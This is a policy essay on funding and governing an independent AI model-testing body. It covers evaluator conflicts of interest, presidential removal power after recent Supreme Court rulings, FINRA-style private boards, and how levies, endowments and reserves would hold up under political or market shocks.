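Weil adds that a government agency able to catch bad verifiers would need the expertise to judge the models itself, which would remove much of the reason for using private verifiers. He overstates this a little, because checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work. The colleges in Gujarat, for example, checked only a fifth of readings. But the agency would still need some people who can tell a good test from a bad one, and each would cost about as much as someone running the tests.

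Congress could keep verifiers competing without letting developers choose among them. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the under secretary would assign each one a licensed verifier at random. Verifiers whose results held up in repeat checks could get more assignments or higher pay, so they would compete on accuracy. Random assignment matters because an official who could choose the verifiers could send a lenient one to a company that the president favors.

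### Evaluators that refuse the labs' money

Some evaluators address the conflict of interest by limiting what they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations. However, it has accepted free model access and computing credits, which can be worth a lot and which a lab can withdraw. Refusing fees removes the reward for a lenient report, but a lab that dislikes METR's findings can still decline to work with it on the next model.

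Labs can't cut the funding of government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but these institutes depend on labs to grant early access to models wherever the law doesn't require it. Commercial evaluators charge the labs they evaluate, as accounting firms charge the companies they audit.

Labs have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their organizations. This could give evaluators much better information than a short test before release, but they would work alongside the people they are judging, perhaps for months. If the lab paid them directly and could end the placement at will, they would be in much the same position as the auditors Gujarat's factories hired. It would be safer for an outside body to appoint and pay them for a fixed term, with a public explanation whenever a lab asks for an evaluator to be removed.

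### Splitting the money by function

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing AI oversight into standards, tools and evaluation, with industry money allowed for shared testing tools but not for safety standards. Labs might pay for the tools through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs common benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

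The reason for the split is that influence over a standard lasts longer than influence over a single test. If a lab persuades an evaluator to overlook a problem, one report is wrong, but if it gets the definition of "safe" loosened, even honest evaluators will pass models that should fail. Defining standards probably also costs much less than testing, which takes a lot of computing power, so a modest appropriation or donation might cover it.

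Standards and tools are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. If the shared software can run only short tests, evaluators will struggle to study what a model does over several days, even if the standard requires it. Labs could pay for the tools, but evaluators should therefore decide what the tools must be able to do.

Nguyen and colleagues are less definite about who would pay for the evaluations, probably the largest of the three expenses. They want any agreement to combine several years of funding with access to models, including those a lab uses only internally, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either one. Labs now usually grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

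A contract that ties funding to access would help, but the consortium could lose both at once if a lab walks away. Labs could protect the funding by paying several years' money into a trust at the start and agreeing that it stays there if they cut off access. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making access a legal duty for very large developers, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing it. Even that might not be enough if a lab expected a damaging report to delay a model worth more than $1 million a day.

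## Boards, removal powers and constitutional limits

A consortium with a guaranteed income and randomly assigned evaluators could still become lenient if somebody can dismiss the people who run it. A levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the SEC still dismissed its chairman in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025 after a new SEC chairman asked her to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that the president can dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. Mark Thomas therefore wants a private board that the president can't dismiss, but it is less clear whether such a board could lawfully enforce rules or set a levy.

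### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The law let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these grounds, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back.

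In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. A 1935 precedent had protected the commissioners by describing their work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion overruled what remained of that precedent. He wrote that an agency always exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

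The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts treated all of these as executive powers. An AI agency that could block a model's release would almost certainly fall under the same rule.

Congress could plausibly protect the directors of Frazier's consortium from dismissal, because the consortium would only test models and publish the results. Roberts contrasted enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. But the consortium would probably lose that protection if it could fine a lab for refusing access to a model. Another agency would have to impose the fine, and the president could dismiss that agency's head.

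A body that works for Congress depends on it for funding. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on science from the early 1970s, closed in 1995 after a new majority stopped funding it. Self-funding would help a consortium of this type a lot. The president already could not dismiss its leaders, and Congress could no longer cut off its funding by failing to act.

Self-funding could make an AI regulator with enforcement powers follow the president more closely than if it had to ask Congress for money every year. Kruly warns that self-funding shifts power to the president, and that risk is greater after *Slaughter* because Congress can no longer protect the leaders of such an agency from dismissal.

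According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still make more positions subject to Senate confirmation, require a quorum, or require a supermajority so that a decision needs a vote from the minority party. A president could weaken a supermajority rule by dismissing the minority party's members, as Trump did at the FTC. A president who wants an agency to do nothing can also use a quorum rule to that end. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed one member. These tools mostly stop an agency from doing too much, but an AI testing body is more likely to fail by doing too little.

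The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints from removal. If it can, a law might protect a chief of testing even though it couldn't protect the agency's head. In a separate opinion, summarized by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a different problem. Congress gave agencies broad powers on the assumption that they would be independent, so courts might now examine those powers more closely. A law that told an AI agency to require "adequate" safety, without saying much more, could be vulnerable.

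### Why the Federal Reserve is an exception

A president may dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and none had tried to until August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her case continues. The majority held that judges can review the cause, that it has to be substantial, and that Trump should have given Cook notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegations are true.

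Roberts justified the exception for the Federal Reserve with history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. In his view, the founding generation wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. He listed the Fed's control over its own budget among the features that set it apart from ordinary politics, but the exception rests on the Fed's history and role rather than its income.

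In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, even though the bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve. The head of an AI agency with the same funding would be no better protected from dismissal.

Congress could instead try giving the AI work to the Federal Reserve's own governors. A footnote in *Cook* seems to address this option. It says the decision doesn't suggest that Congress could give the central bank additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is far removed from monetary policy.

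Another agency might claim its own exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court would look for a founding-era counterpart. AI testing has no obvious one. The justices who sided with Slaughter cited three early government boards, including one that oversaw the Mint, and the majority answered that presidents could dismiss those boards' members too.

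The Federal Reserve's exception seems fairly safe despite the close vote. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the governors' protection is unconstitutional. The others mainly objected to deciding so much so early. An AI body, however, is unlikely to share the exception.

### Thomas's private board

Mark Thomas accepts that any federal supervisor will now follow the party in power, so he relies on the private self-regulatory organization (SRO) for independence. Under his plan, only the board could remove a governor, and governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Governors with no significant business ties to the industry would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The labs would elect the industry governors together instead of each having a seat, although each founding lab might get its own seat for a transitional period.

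A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto a winner but would not have to approve one. Since there would be no independent governors at the start, the statute would name the first group or create a selection committee that includes industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives.

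The plan assumes that a private board can enforce federal rules without becoming part of the executive branch. It also assumes that government supervision can be strong enough to satisfy the courts without giving the president control of the board.

### Can a private board enforce federal law?

If a federal agency audited labs and punished violations, it would exercise executive power under *Slaughter*, and a private body with the same job would do the same things to labs. Morgan (2026) objects to a private AI regulator on this ground in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, a post for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Constitution's Appointments Clause lets people exercise significant federal authority only if the president, a court or a department head has appointed them, and senior posts also require Senate consent. FINRA's officials examine brokers and enforce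 securities law without being appointed this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional, so an AI version would be too. The foundation has made the same argument about FINRA in a court brief.

FINRA's defenders can answer that courts have usually treated it as a private body. Brokers set up its predecessor, and the government doesn't choose its governors. This answer is reasonable, but courts could still reject it. In a 2024 case about FINRA, one judge on the federal appeals court in Washington thought FINRA probably exercises executive power unlawfully. The other two judges left that question open.

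The PCAOB could not use the same defense. Congress called it a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members, and all parties in a 2010 Supreme Court case agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The law let the SEC dismiss a board member only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for good cause too. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck out the board members' protection and let the rest of the law stand, including the levy that funds the board.

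The Supreme Court's 1995 ruling on Amtrak, the passenger railroad, offers a rough test of whether a new body would count as part of the government. The Court treated Amtrak as governmental because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's supervisor would only veto candidates, which should help a new body count as private. A statute that named the first independent governors would make the board look more governmental, so a selection committee with a minority of officials seems safer.

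### The limits on delegating power to private bodies

The private nondelegation doctrine limits even a truly private board, because it bars Congress from letting private parties use government power unsupervised. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set working hours for the whole industry, including competitors who objected. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed minimum prices but a federal commission set them. An AI law that let the three biggest labs set a levy for their rivals would look much like the first coal law.

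A court applied the same doctrine to FINRA in November 2024, in the case on which the three judges disagreed. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through an expedited process. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and a brokerage that can't trade may go out of business before it can win an appeal. The court held that expelling Alpine before SEC review was probably unlawful, but it let FINRA continue the hearing.

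A private board should therefore not expel a lab for refusing to pay an AI levy until the supervisor has reviewed the case. The argument for prior review would be stronger if expulsion also stopped the lab from releasing models. But the lab would keep its money during the review, and a supervisor that favored the lab could draw the review out. Congress could reduce this problem by making an unpaid levy an ordinary debt with interest, which a court could order the lab to pay without taking its models off the market.

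In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate doping and track safety in horse racing under the FTC. Two years later an appeals court in New Orleans held the law unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not change one it disliked. Congress soon gave the FTC power to modify the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider. A levy law would therefore be safer if it let the supervisor change the rate as well as approve it.

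The Supreme Court had just ruled on a levy, and that ruling is the most useful one for a consortium. Telephone companies must pay a share of their revenue into a universal service fund, which subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need each quarter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 14 days to change the estimates, which then determine the percentage that companies pay.

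Opponents called this an unlawful tax that Congress had delegated twice, first to the FCC and then to a private nonprofit. The Court upheld it 6–3. It found that the law gave the FCC enough guidance without setting a maximum dollar amount, and that the nonprofit only advised the FCC, which appoints its directors and approves its budget. A private AI board could therefore calculate a levy as long as a federal agency decides the amount. The Constitution doesn't require Thomas's floor and ceiling, but they would make the levy harder to challenge.

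FINRA has somewhat more freedom with its fees. A fee change it filed on 28 April took effect as soon as the SEC received it (SEC, 2026), though the SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days. This is quick, but an AI body with five payers would do better to wait for approval, since any of them could afford to sue if that step were skipped.

The decisions support opposite choices about whether the government should appoint the board. In the telephone case, it helped that the government appoints the nonprofit's directors. For the PCAOB and Amtrak, government appointments were a reason to treat the body as part of the government, and *Slaughter* would then let the president control its leaders if they exercised executive power. Thomas's veto is a reasonable attempt at a compromise, but no court has ruled on a body with exactly that design.

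### How politics returns through the supervisor

The securities industry shows how a supervisor's role can grow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door that it hoped never to use. Congress later extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power to review self-regulatory organizations' disciplinary decisions and rewrite their rules. The SEC also put informal pressure on these organizations.

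Cato considers some of this oversight justified, because an organization that can end a company's business needs public control. But each added approval or appeal reduces the speed that was supposed to justify using a private regulator. Under *Slaughter*, giving the supervisor more power also gives the president more power.

Thomas would limit the supervisor to certain subjects and make it seek public comment on its requests, give reasons for its rules and defend them in court. These limits would slow a hostile administration and expose what it was doing. They would help less against delay, because it's hard to sue over an approval that keeps being postponed. A deadline after which a proposed budget takes effect if the supervisor hasn't acted, like the FCC's 14 days, would help more. Congress would need to apply such deadlines carefully, because courts may be less willing to accept silence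 as approval for a new safety rule than for a cost estimate.

The veto over candidates is a slower way to influence the board. If terms are evenly staggered, the share of seats that come up during one presidential term is

share of seats = 4 ÷ length of a board term in years

With six-year terms, an administration could veto candidates for two-thirds of the seats before the next election. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, so only two of the seven seats normally open in a four-year presidential term. Thomas's minimum of just over four years would let an administration veto candidates for nearly every seat. Terms of eight or ten years would protect the board better, although a bad board member would also stay longer.

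Securities law is also less protective than Thomas's plan because it lets the SEC remove an SRO's director who has willfully broken the law, abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. Leaving this power out would make an AI board more independent, but a court might then doubt that the government really supervises it.

Cato itself proposes that several private bodies test models for different dangers, each under an agency that knows the subject. Government agencies would keep the power to fine a lab or stop a release. This resembles Frazier's division between testing and regulation, and it would avoid most of the constitutional problems. The evaluators would still depend on an agency to act on a bad result, but they could publish it even if the agency did nothing.

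### FINRA's board and its request to change it

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas, plus the chief executive. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) of 6 April explains that firms elect seven of the industry governors, and that the board appoints the other three and all the public governors from a nominating committee's recommended candidates. Firms vote only for candidates in their own size class, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) of 8 June, so the biggest brokers cannot choose the small firms' representatives. Governors serve three-year terms, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*.

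The public majority on FINRA's board dates back to a scandal at its predecessor, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1996 the SEC found that the predecessor had failed to police Nasdaq and that traders who made money there had too much influence over it. The SEC ordered it to make 14 changes, including more independent representation in its governance.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to end the public majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. Excluding the chief executive's seat, public governors would hold between 5 of 12 seats and 9 of 19 (41.7 to 47.4 percent). Governors could serve nine consecutive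 years instead of six.

FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006 and industry governors would bring useful expertise. Its professional staff decide on enforcement, and member firms take no part in judging cases. The audit committee would keep its public majority. These are real protections, and a one-seat change on the board need not affect any particular investigation.

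The request would also allow industry majorities on other committees, including the one that nominates governors. Control of that committee may matter more than the board's overall balance, because the industry could use it to favor public governors who rarely disagree with it. That would weaken the protection the public seats provide, even if their number stayed the same.

FINRA needs the SEC's approval for this change, but apparently doesn't need a new law. The founders of an AI consortium should therefore put the balance of seats and the nomination rules in the statute, or in a trust agreement if the body is voluntary. Otherwise the labs and a friendly supervisor could undo them without anyone else's approval.

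### Seats, vacancies and later jobs

The groups in Frazier's consortium should not all have equal power, because some have the same interests. An insurer owned by a lab should count as industry, and so should a cloud company with a large stake in a lab.

A 13-vote board could give four votes to labs, two to insurers of businesses that use AI, and seven to independent researchers and public representatives. The labs and insurers together would then have six votes, one short of a majority. Government officials could attend but not vote, because the president can dismiss them and a voting seat would give the White House direct influence over the board's decisions.

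Thomas's rule for choosing independent governors would weaken this majority. A candidate needs support from a majority of the industry governors, so if the four lab governors made up that group, two of them could block anyone. If two independent governors left and the labs blocked every replacement, there would be only five independent governors and six from labs and insurers. Governors should therefore stay until their successors arrive, and an outside scientific body could fill any seat left empty for more than a few months. Thomas has a good reason to require both groups' approval, since labs are more likely to respect governors they accepted. But requiring the labs' approval could also exclude the candidates most willing to publish bad news about them.

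The prospect of a future job can also influence governors. Federal law bars Federal Reserve governors from working for a member bank for two years after they leave, unless they served the full term they were appointed to. An AI consortium could adopt a similar ban for its governors and senior evaluators, preferably without the exception, and pay them while it lasts. The ban should also cover consulting fees and shares in labs. Extending it to every engineer would probably make hiring too difficult, because people who can earn $1 million a year at a lab would hesitate to take a job that kept them out of the industry afterwards.

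FINRA's rules are a partial model for handling conflicts that arise during a term. A governor who no longer qualifies for their category of seat must leave if the other governors find that staying would upset the required balance. Automatic departure would be safer for an AI board when an independent governor takes money from a lab, because colleagues wouldn't have to vote against a friend.

Even a well-balanced board should not vote on whether to publish individual test results. It could set the general policy and the budget, and leave the staff to publish results on a fixed schedule. To block a report, a lab that won over a majority of the board would then have to get a public rule changed, which is much harder to hide than the suppression of one report.

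### Which legal form can use which money

The legal form limits the choice of funding, although Congress can widen it by statute.

| Funding source | Federal agency | Supervised private body | Voluntary private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Yes | Yes, as a grant | Yes, as a grant |
| Draw on the Federal Reserve | Yes, by statute | Untested in court | Untested in court |
| Compulsory levy | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute, if the supervisor controls the rate | No, only voluntary dues |
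| Trust endowed by labs | Only if Congress allows gifts | Yes, unless its statute forbids it | Yes |
| Insurers' contributions | Only if Congress allows gifts | Yes, unless its statute forbids it | Yes |

The law lets the Commerce Secretary accept gifts for the department's work, so CAISI could probably already take money from labs or insurers. However, the Secretary would control that money and could redirect CAISI as easily as now.

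Congress often gives public money to private organizations, so funding a private consortium from the Federal Reserve might well survive a challenge, even though the 2024 CFPB decision did not cover funding for a private body. But the funding might not last. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit, two years in advance to protect it from politics. In July 2025, Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already granted, and the corporation announced within weeks that it would shut down.

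A voluntary body is the only form that can start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor an antitrust-exempt agreement among labs. The body could then write testing guidelines for CAISI's approval, and the government could choose to buy AI only from labs that followed them. Labs that want federal contracts would have a reason to pay dues, but only as long as the president kept that condition in place.

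## The funding options compared in figures and under stress

A consortium costing $300 million a year could cover its budget with a levy of 41 cents on every $1,000 that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026, or with the returns on a $7.5 billion endowment. The levy is far easier to start, but a hostile government or an AI slump could cut its income by 40 percent or more within a year, while a slump would cost the endowment less than a tenth. A levy combined with a reserve and a small endowment would keep the consortium funded through most such crises, but it would not protect the consortium from a change in the people who run it.

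### A budget of $300 million

The $300 million is an assumption, and only the salary figure in it has a source. Half of it pays 150 technical staff $1 million each, the benchmark Thomas uses. Another $100 million buys computing power for tests, and the last $50 million covers security, offices, lawyers and administration.

Salaries affect the total most. The pay cap in the Trahan–Obernolte draft is less than a third of Thomas's benchmark. If the same 150 people accepted that cap, they would cost under $50 million and the budget would fall to about $200 million. The capital, levy and premiums needed would fall in proportion. At $300 million, the consortium would cost about 27 times what CAISI had in June 2026 but less than a fifth of what FINRA expects to collect this year.

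### What each source would have to supply

An endowment that pays out 4 percent a year needs $300 million ÷ 0.04, or $7.5 billion. That is about 750 times what the labs and several philanthropists pledged to start their joint AI Safety Fund in 2023. A fund that runs down over ten years, and earns 3 percent a year more than costs rise, needs much less:

$300 million × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.03 = $2.56 billion

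Both figures depend on investments growing faster than costs. If costs outpaced returns by 3 percentage points a year, the ten-year fund would run out in its eighth year. The endowment would run out in its nineteenth year if it kept paying the full costs.

The big technology companies could afford either sum, at least on paper. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their latest plans for capital spending, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, so $7.5 billion is less than four days of that spending.

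Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is a better measure, and it is much smaller. The companies' combined total was $62.4 billion over the past year, down 70 percent, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. An endowment would take 12 percent of the yearly total, and a $300 million levy would take half a percent.

Thomas would set the levy as a share of computing spending. The four companies' capital spending is a rough substitute for that base, and at the midpoint of their plans the rate is

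$300 million ÷ $730 billion = 0.041 percent

Amazon would pay about $90 million, Google $82 million, Microsoft $70 million and Meta $58 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay only indirectly, through the price of the computing they rent.

Some of this spending is not for AI. In the third quarter, about a third of Amazon's spending went to businesses other than its cloud division. Leaving out a third of Amazon's total for the year would raise the rate only to 0.046 percent. Estimates of the total also differ. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts it close to $750 billion, but this hardly changes the rate. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, a rate of 0.03 percent would be enough.

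To raise $300 million by giving 1 percent of their AI premiums, insurers would have to collect $30 billion in those premiums. If they collected only $1 billion, they would have to give 30 percent, which no insurer would do. Car insurers have never paid for anything this large. Their highway safety institute and its data affiliate together spend about $39 million a year, according to the latest filings on ProPublica.

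The $300 million draw from the Federal Reserve would equal two-thirds of the CFPB's reduced cap for 2025 and 64 percent of its cap for 2026. Congress could reach that amount by setting the draw at 6 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating spending, the base used in the CFPB's formula, and adjusting it for changes in wages from the consortium's first year.

### Five shocks

**A hostile president.** In fiscal 2026 Vought, under court orders, requested 58 percent of what the CFPB could have drawn. An official who treated the consortium the same way would request $175 million, a loss of $125 million. A levy has the same weakness if a supervisor who answers to the president can approve a smaller budget.

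The courts have narrowed this discretion but not removed it. Judge Aiken held in September that the CFPB's director has a duty to request money, but the director still decides how much is reasonably necessary. Vought has since left the post, according to National Law Review. Bruce Johnson, Trump's nominee to run the bureau, is awaiting Senate confirmation and would have the same discretion.

A president has no direct way to reduce payments from insurers or a trust. He could still use labs' desire for federal contracts to pressure them not to renew a fund when it runs out.

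**A hostile Congress.** In 2025 Congress cut the CFPB's funding cap by 46 percent. The same cut would cost the consortium about $137 million a year, whether Congress applied it to a Federal Reserve draw or to the rate of a levy.

The CFPB's opponents kept trying to change how it is funded, and on 16 September 2026 a House committee voted 28–21 to put it under annual appropriations, according to National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations*. The bill is unlikely to pass once Democrats take over in January.

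The Congressional Research Service lists other bills from the same Congress, including one that would limit how much unspent money the bureau may keep and another that would move its staff to the ordinary civil service pay scale. A bill like the second would be especially dangerous for an AI body that spends half its budget on $1 million salaries, because the body could lose most of its engineers even if its income stayed the same.

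If AI spending fell 40 percent, from $730 billion to $438 billion, a levy fixed at 0.041 percent of that spending would raise $180 million, $120 million less than needed.

Most signs still point to higher spending. The companies have said they will spend more in 2027, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). But investors are getting nervous. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after the October results, Business Standard reports, and Alphabet and Meta are now seeking new money from shareholders. Spending of $438 billion also would not be unusually low by recent standards, since Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent only about $250 billion in 2024.

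Such a slump would probably hit the stock market too. If a trust's investments fell by a quarter, an endowment that bases its payout on a three-year average would pay $275 million in the first year, and less in the next two if prices didn't recover. The ten-year fund could still pay $300 million a year, but it would run out almost three years early. If insurers gave a fixed percentage of their AI premiums, and those premiums shrank as fast as AI spending, their contributions would fall by $120 million.

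**One large lab refuses to pay.** The levy would lose $82 million if Google refused to pay its share. A levy charged directly to five labs could lose $120 million if a lab that owed 40 percent refused. Funding from the Federal Reserve, insurers, or a trust that already holds its money would not fall.

**If an AI disaster bankrupts insurers**, they might stop paying altogether, which would cost the consortium $300 million. The other sources don't depend on insurers, so they would lose nothing directly. But a disaster that size would very likely cause a slump in AI spending too, and then the levy would also lose its $120 million.

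In the table, each funding source faces the same shock. The last five rows show the income lost in the first year, out of $300 million. The levy has a fixed rate and no floor.

| | Insurers | Endowment | Ten-year fund | Federal Reserve draw | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | $30 billion in AI premiums, at 1% | $7.5 billion | $2.6 billion | 64% of CFPB's 2026 cap | 0.041% of capital spending |
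| Who sets the amount? | Members, by formula | Labs, once | Labs, at each renewal | Congress, then the director | Congress and the supervisor |
| Who can stop it? | Any insurer, for its own share | No donor, but trustees can delay | Labs, by not renewing | Congress or the director | Congress, courts or the supervisor |
| Who gains from lenient tests? | Insurers of labs, sometimes | Labs | Labs | An administration in a hurry | Labs and cloud companies that own stakes in them |
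| Does income grow with the work? | Slowly | With markets | No | Slowly | Yes, if AI spending does |
| What happens in a bad year? | Steady until insurers leave | Payout falls gradually | Pays in full, ends sooner | Steady | Falls with AI spending |
| Hostile president | $0 | $0 | $0 | $125 million | $125 million |
| Hostile Congress | $0 | $0 | $0 | $137 million | $137 million |
| AI spending falls 40% | Up to $120 million | $25 million | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
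| One large lab refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $82 million |
| Disaster bankrupts insurers | Up to $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two trusts do best in the bottom half of the table because the comparison assumes someone has already given them billions of dollars, which nobody has offered to do. The levy does worst, but it is the only source that could plausibly raise $300 million next year and more the year after, if Congress passed the law. So it makes sense to start from a levy and see how many of its losses better design could prevent.

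### A levy with a reserve and a small endowment

Suppose the levy supplies $270 million of the budget and an endowment supplies $30 million, which makes the normal levy rate 0.037 percent. Congress sets a floor of 0.03 percent and a ceiling of 0.07 percent, which would raise $219 million and $511 million at current spending. Between those limits, the rate is set to raise the amount the budget requires, so it rises when spending falls. The consortium also builds a reserve worth one or two years' costs, $300 million or $600 million.

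| Shock | Yearly income | Yearly gap | A one-year reserve lasts | A two-year reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President holds the levy at the floor | $249 million | $51 million | Almost 6 years | Almost 12 years |
| Congress cuts the levy by 46% | $176 million | $124 million | Over 2 years | Almost 5 years |
| Congress repeals the levy | $30 million | $270 million | 13 months | 27 months |
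| AI spending falls 40% | $300 million | None | Not needed | Not needed |
| Google withholds its share | $226 million | $74 million | 4 years | 8 years |
| Levy at the floor while AI spending falls 40% | $159 million | $141 million | 2 years | 4 years |

A high enough ceiling on the rate protects funding in a slump. To raise the same money from $438 billion, the rate must rise to about 0.062 percent, which a ceiling of 0.05 percent would have forbidden. The companies together would pay the same total as before, though they would surely complain about the higher percentage. A ceiling of 0.07 percent would limit the money raised only once spending had fallen by 47 percent.

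The floor limits what a hostile supervisor can take away, but only if it covers spending as well as collection. Otherwise the supervisor could let the levy bring in $219 million but approve a budget of only $50 million. The law should say that the consortium may always spend the floor amount and may draw on its reserve, without anyone's approval, to bring its spending up to last year's budget. A full reserve should never become a reason to collect less than the floor, as it did for Vought.

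A reserve of one year's costs is enough for most single shocks. It would last through a lawsuit of up to four years over Google's share, after which the court could order Google to pay what it owed, with interest. After a 46 percent cut, it would last past the next congressional election. The reason to hold a second year's costs is the combination in the last row, a hostile president during a slump, which could easily happen. Two years' costs would then last roughly one presidential term.

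Building a two-year reserve would take two and a half years with the levy at its ceiling, where it brings in about $240 million a year more than the consortium needs from it. Companies would pay nearly double in the meantime. If the levy ran at its normal rate from the first day, some of the reserve would come from salaries budgeted for unfilled jobs, because a new body spends slowly at first. The CFPB drew less than a third of its cap in fiscal 2011, while it was still hiring.

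The $750 million endowment is for work that displeases the levy's payers, such as repeating a test whose result a lab disputes or defending a published finding in court. Half of its $30 million a year could pay for 15 engineers, and the other half for computing and other costs. This is the only income that would continue if the levy were repealed. Funding the endowment would take 3 percent of the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged, but a lab's foundation is an awkward source of money for work that labs dislike, and it would have to give up any say over the trustees.

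Automatic payment is the easiest part to put in place. The law sets a formula and a due date, and companies pay straight into the consortium's account without any official requesting or releasing the money. For a Federal Reserve draw, this alone would prevent the $125 million loss under a president like Trump. For a levy it prevents less, because a supervisor can still cut the budget to the floor. But the supervisor would have to sign a decision to do so, which an affected party could challenge in court more easily than an official's failure to act.

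### What these protections cost in accountability

The ceiling makes the consortium more accountable, but the other parts make it harder to control. They would benefit a wasteful or mistaken consortium as much as a good one.

A percentage floor can become far too generous. If spending reached $1 trillion, a floor of 0.03 percent would be $300 million, which is now the consortium's full budget, and nobody could reduce its income below that without a new law. At $2 trillion, the floor would be $600 million. Congress could avoid this by setting the floor at 0.03 percent or a fixed dollar amount, whichever is lower, and adjusting the dollar amount as salaries change. A floor based on the previous year's budget would be a mistake, since a hostile supervisor could lower it a little every year.

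The reserve would let an unelected board keep operating for a year or two after elected politicians voted to end its funding. Two years is arguably long enough for voters to confirm or reverse that choice, but not everyone will agree, and the bill to limit the CFPB's unspent funds shows that a large balance attracts opponents. The consortium should publish its target for the reserve and use any excess to reduce the next year's levy.

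The endowment should fund only a tenth of the budget, mainly because voters could never stop its payments. A full endowment of $7.5 billion would protect the consortium better but leave elected politicians with almost no financial control over it.

When payment is automatic, nobody has to explain each year what the money is for. Audits and hearings can replace some of that explanation, as they do at the CFPB, but they depend on cooperation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) that the bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision. A law for the consortium should require it to publish its budget, test plan and results on fixed dates, and let a court enforce this. Making payment conditional on publication would allow whoever decided whether the condition had been met to stop the money.

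### Shocks that money can't absorb

The same GAO report, released on 1 December, provides the best evidence of what happens when an agency's leaders no longer want to do its work. The CFPB closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases, saying they did not fit its new priorities.

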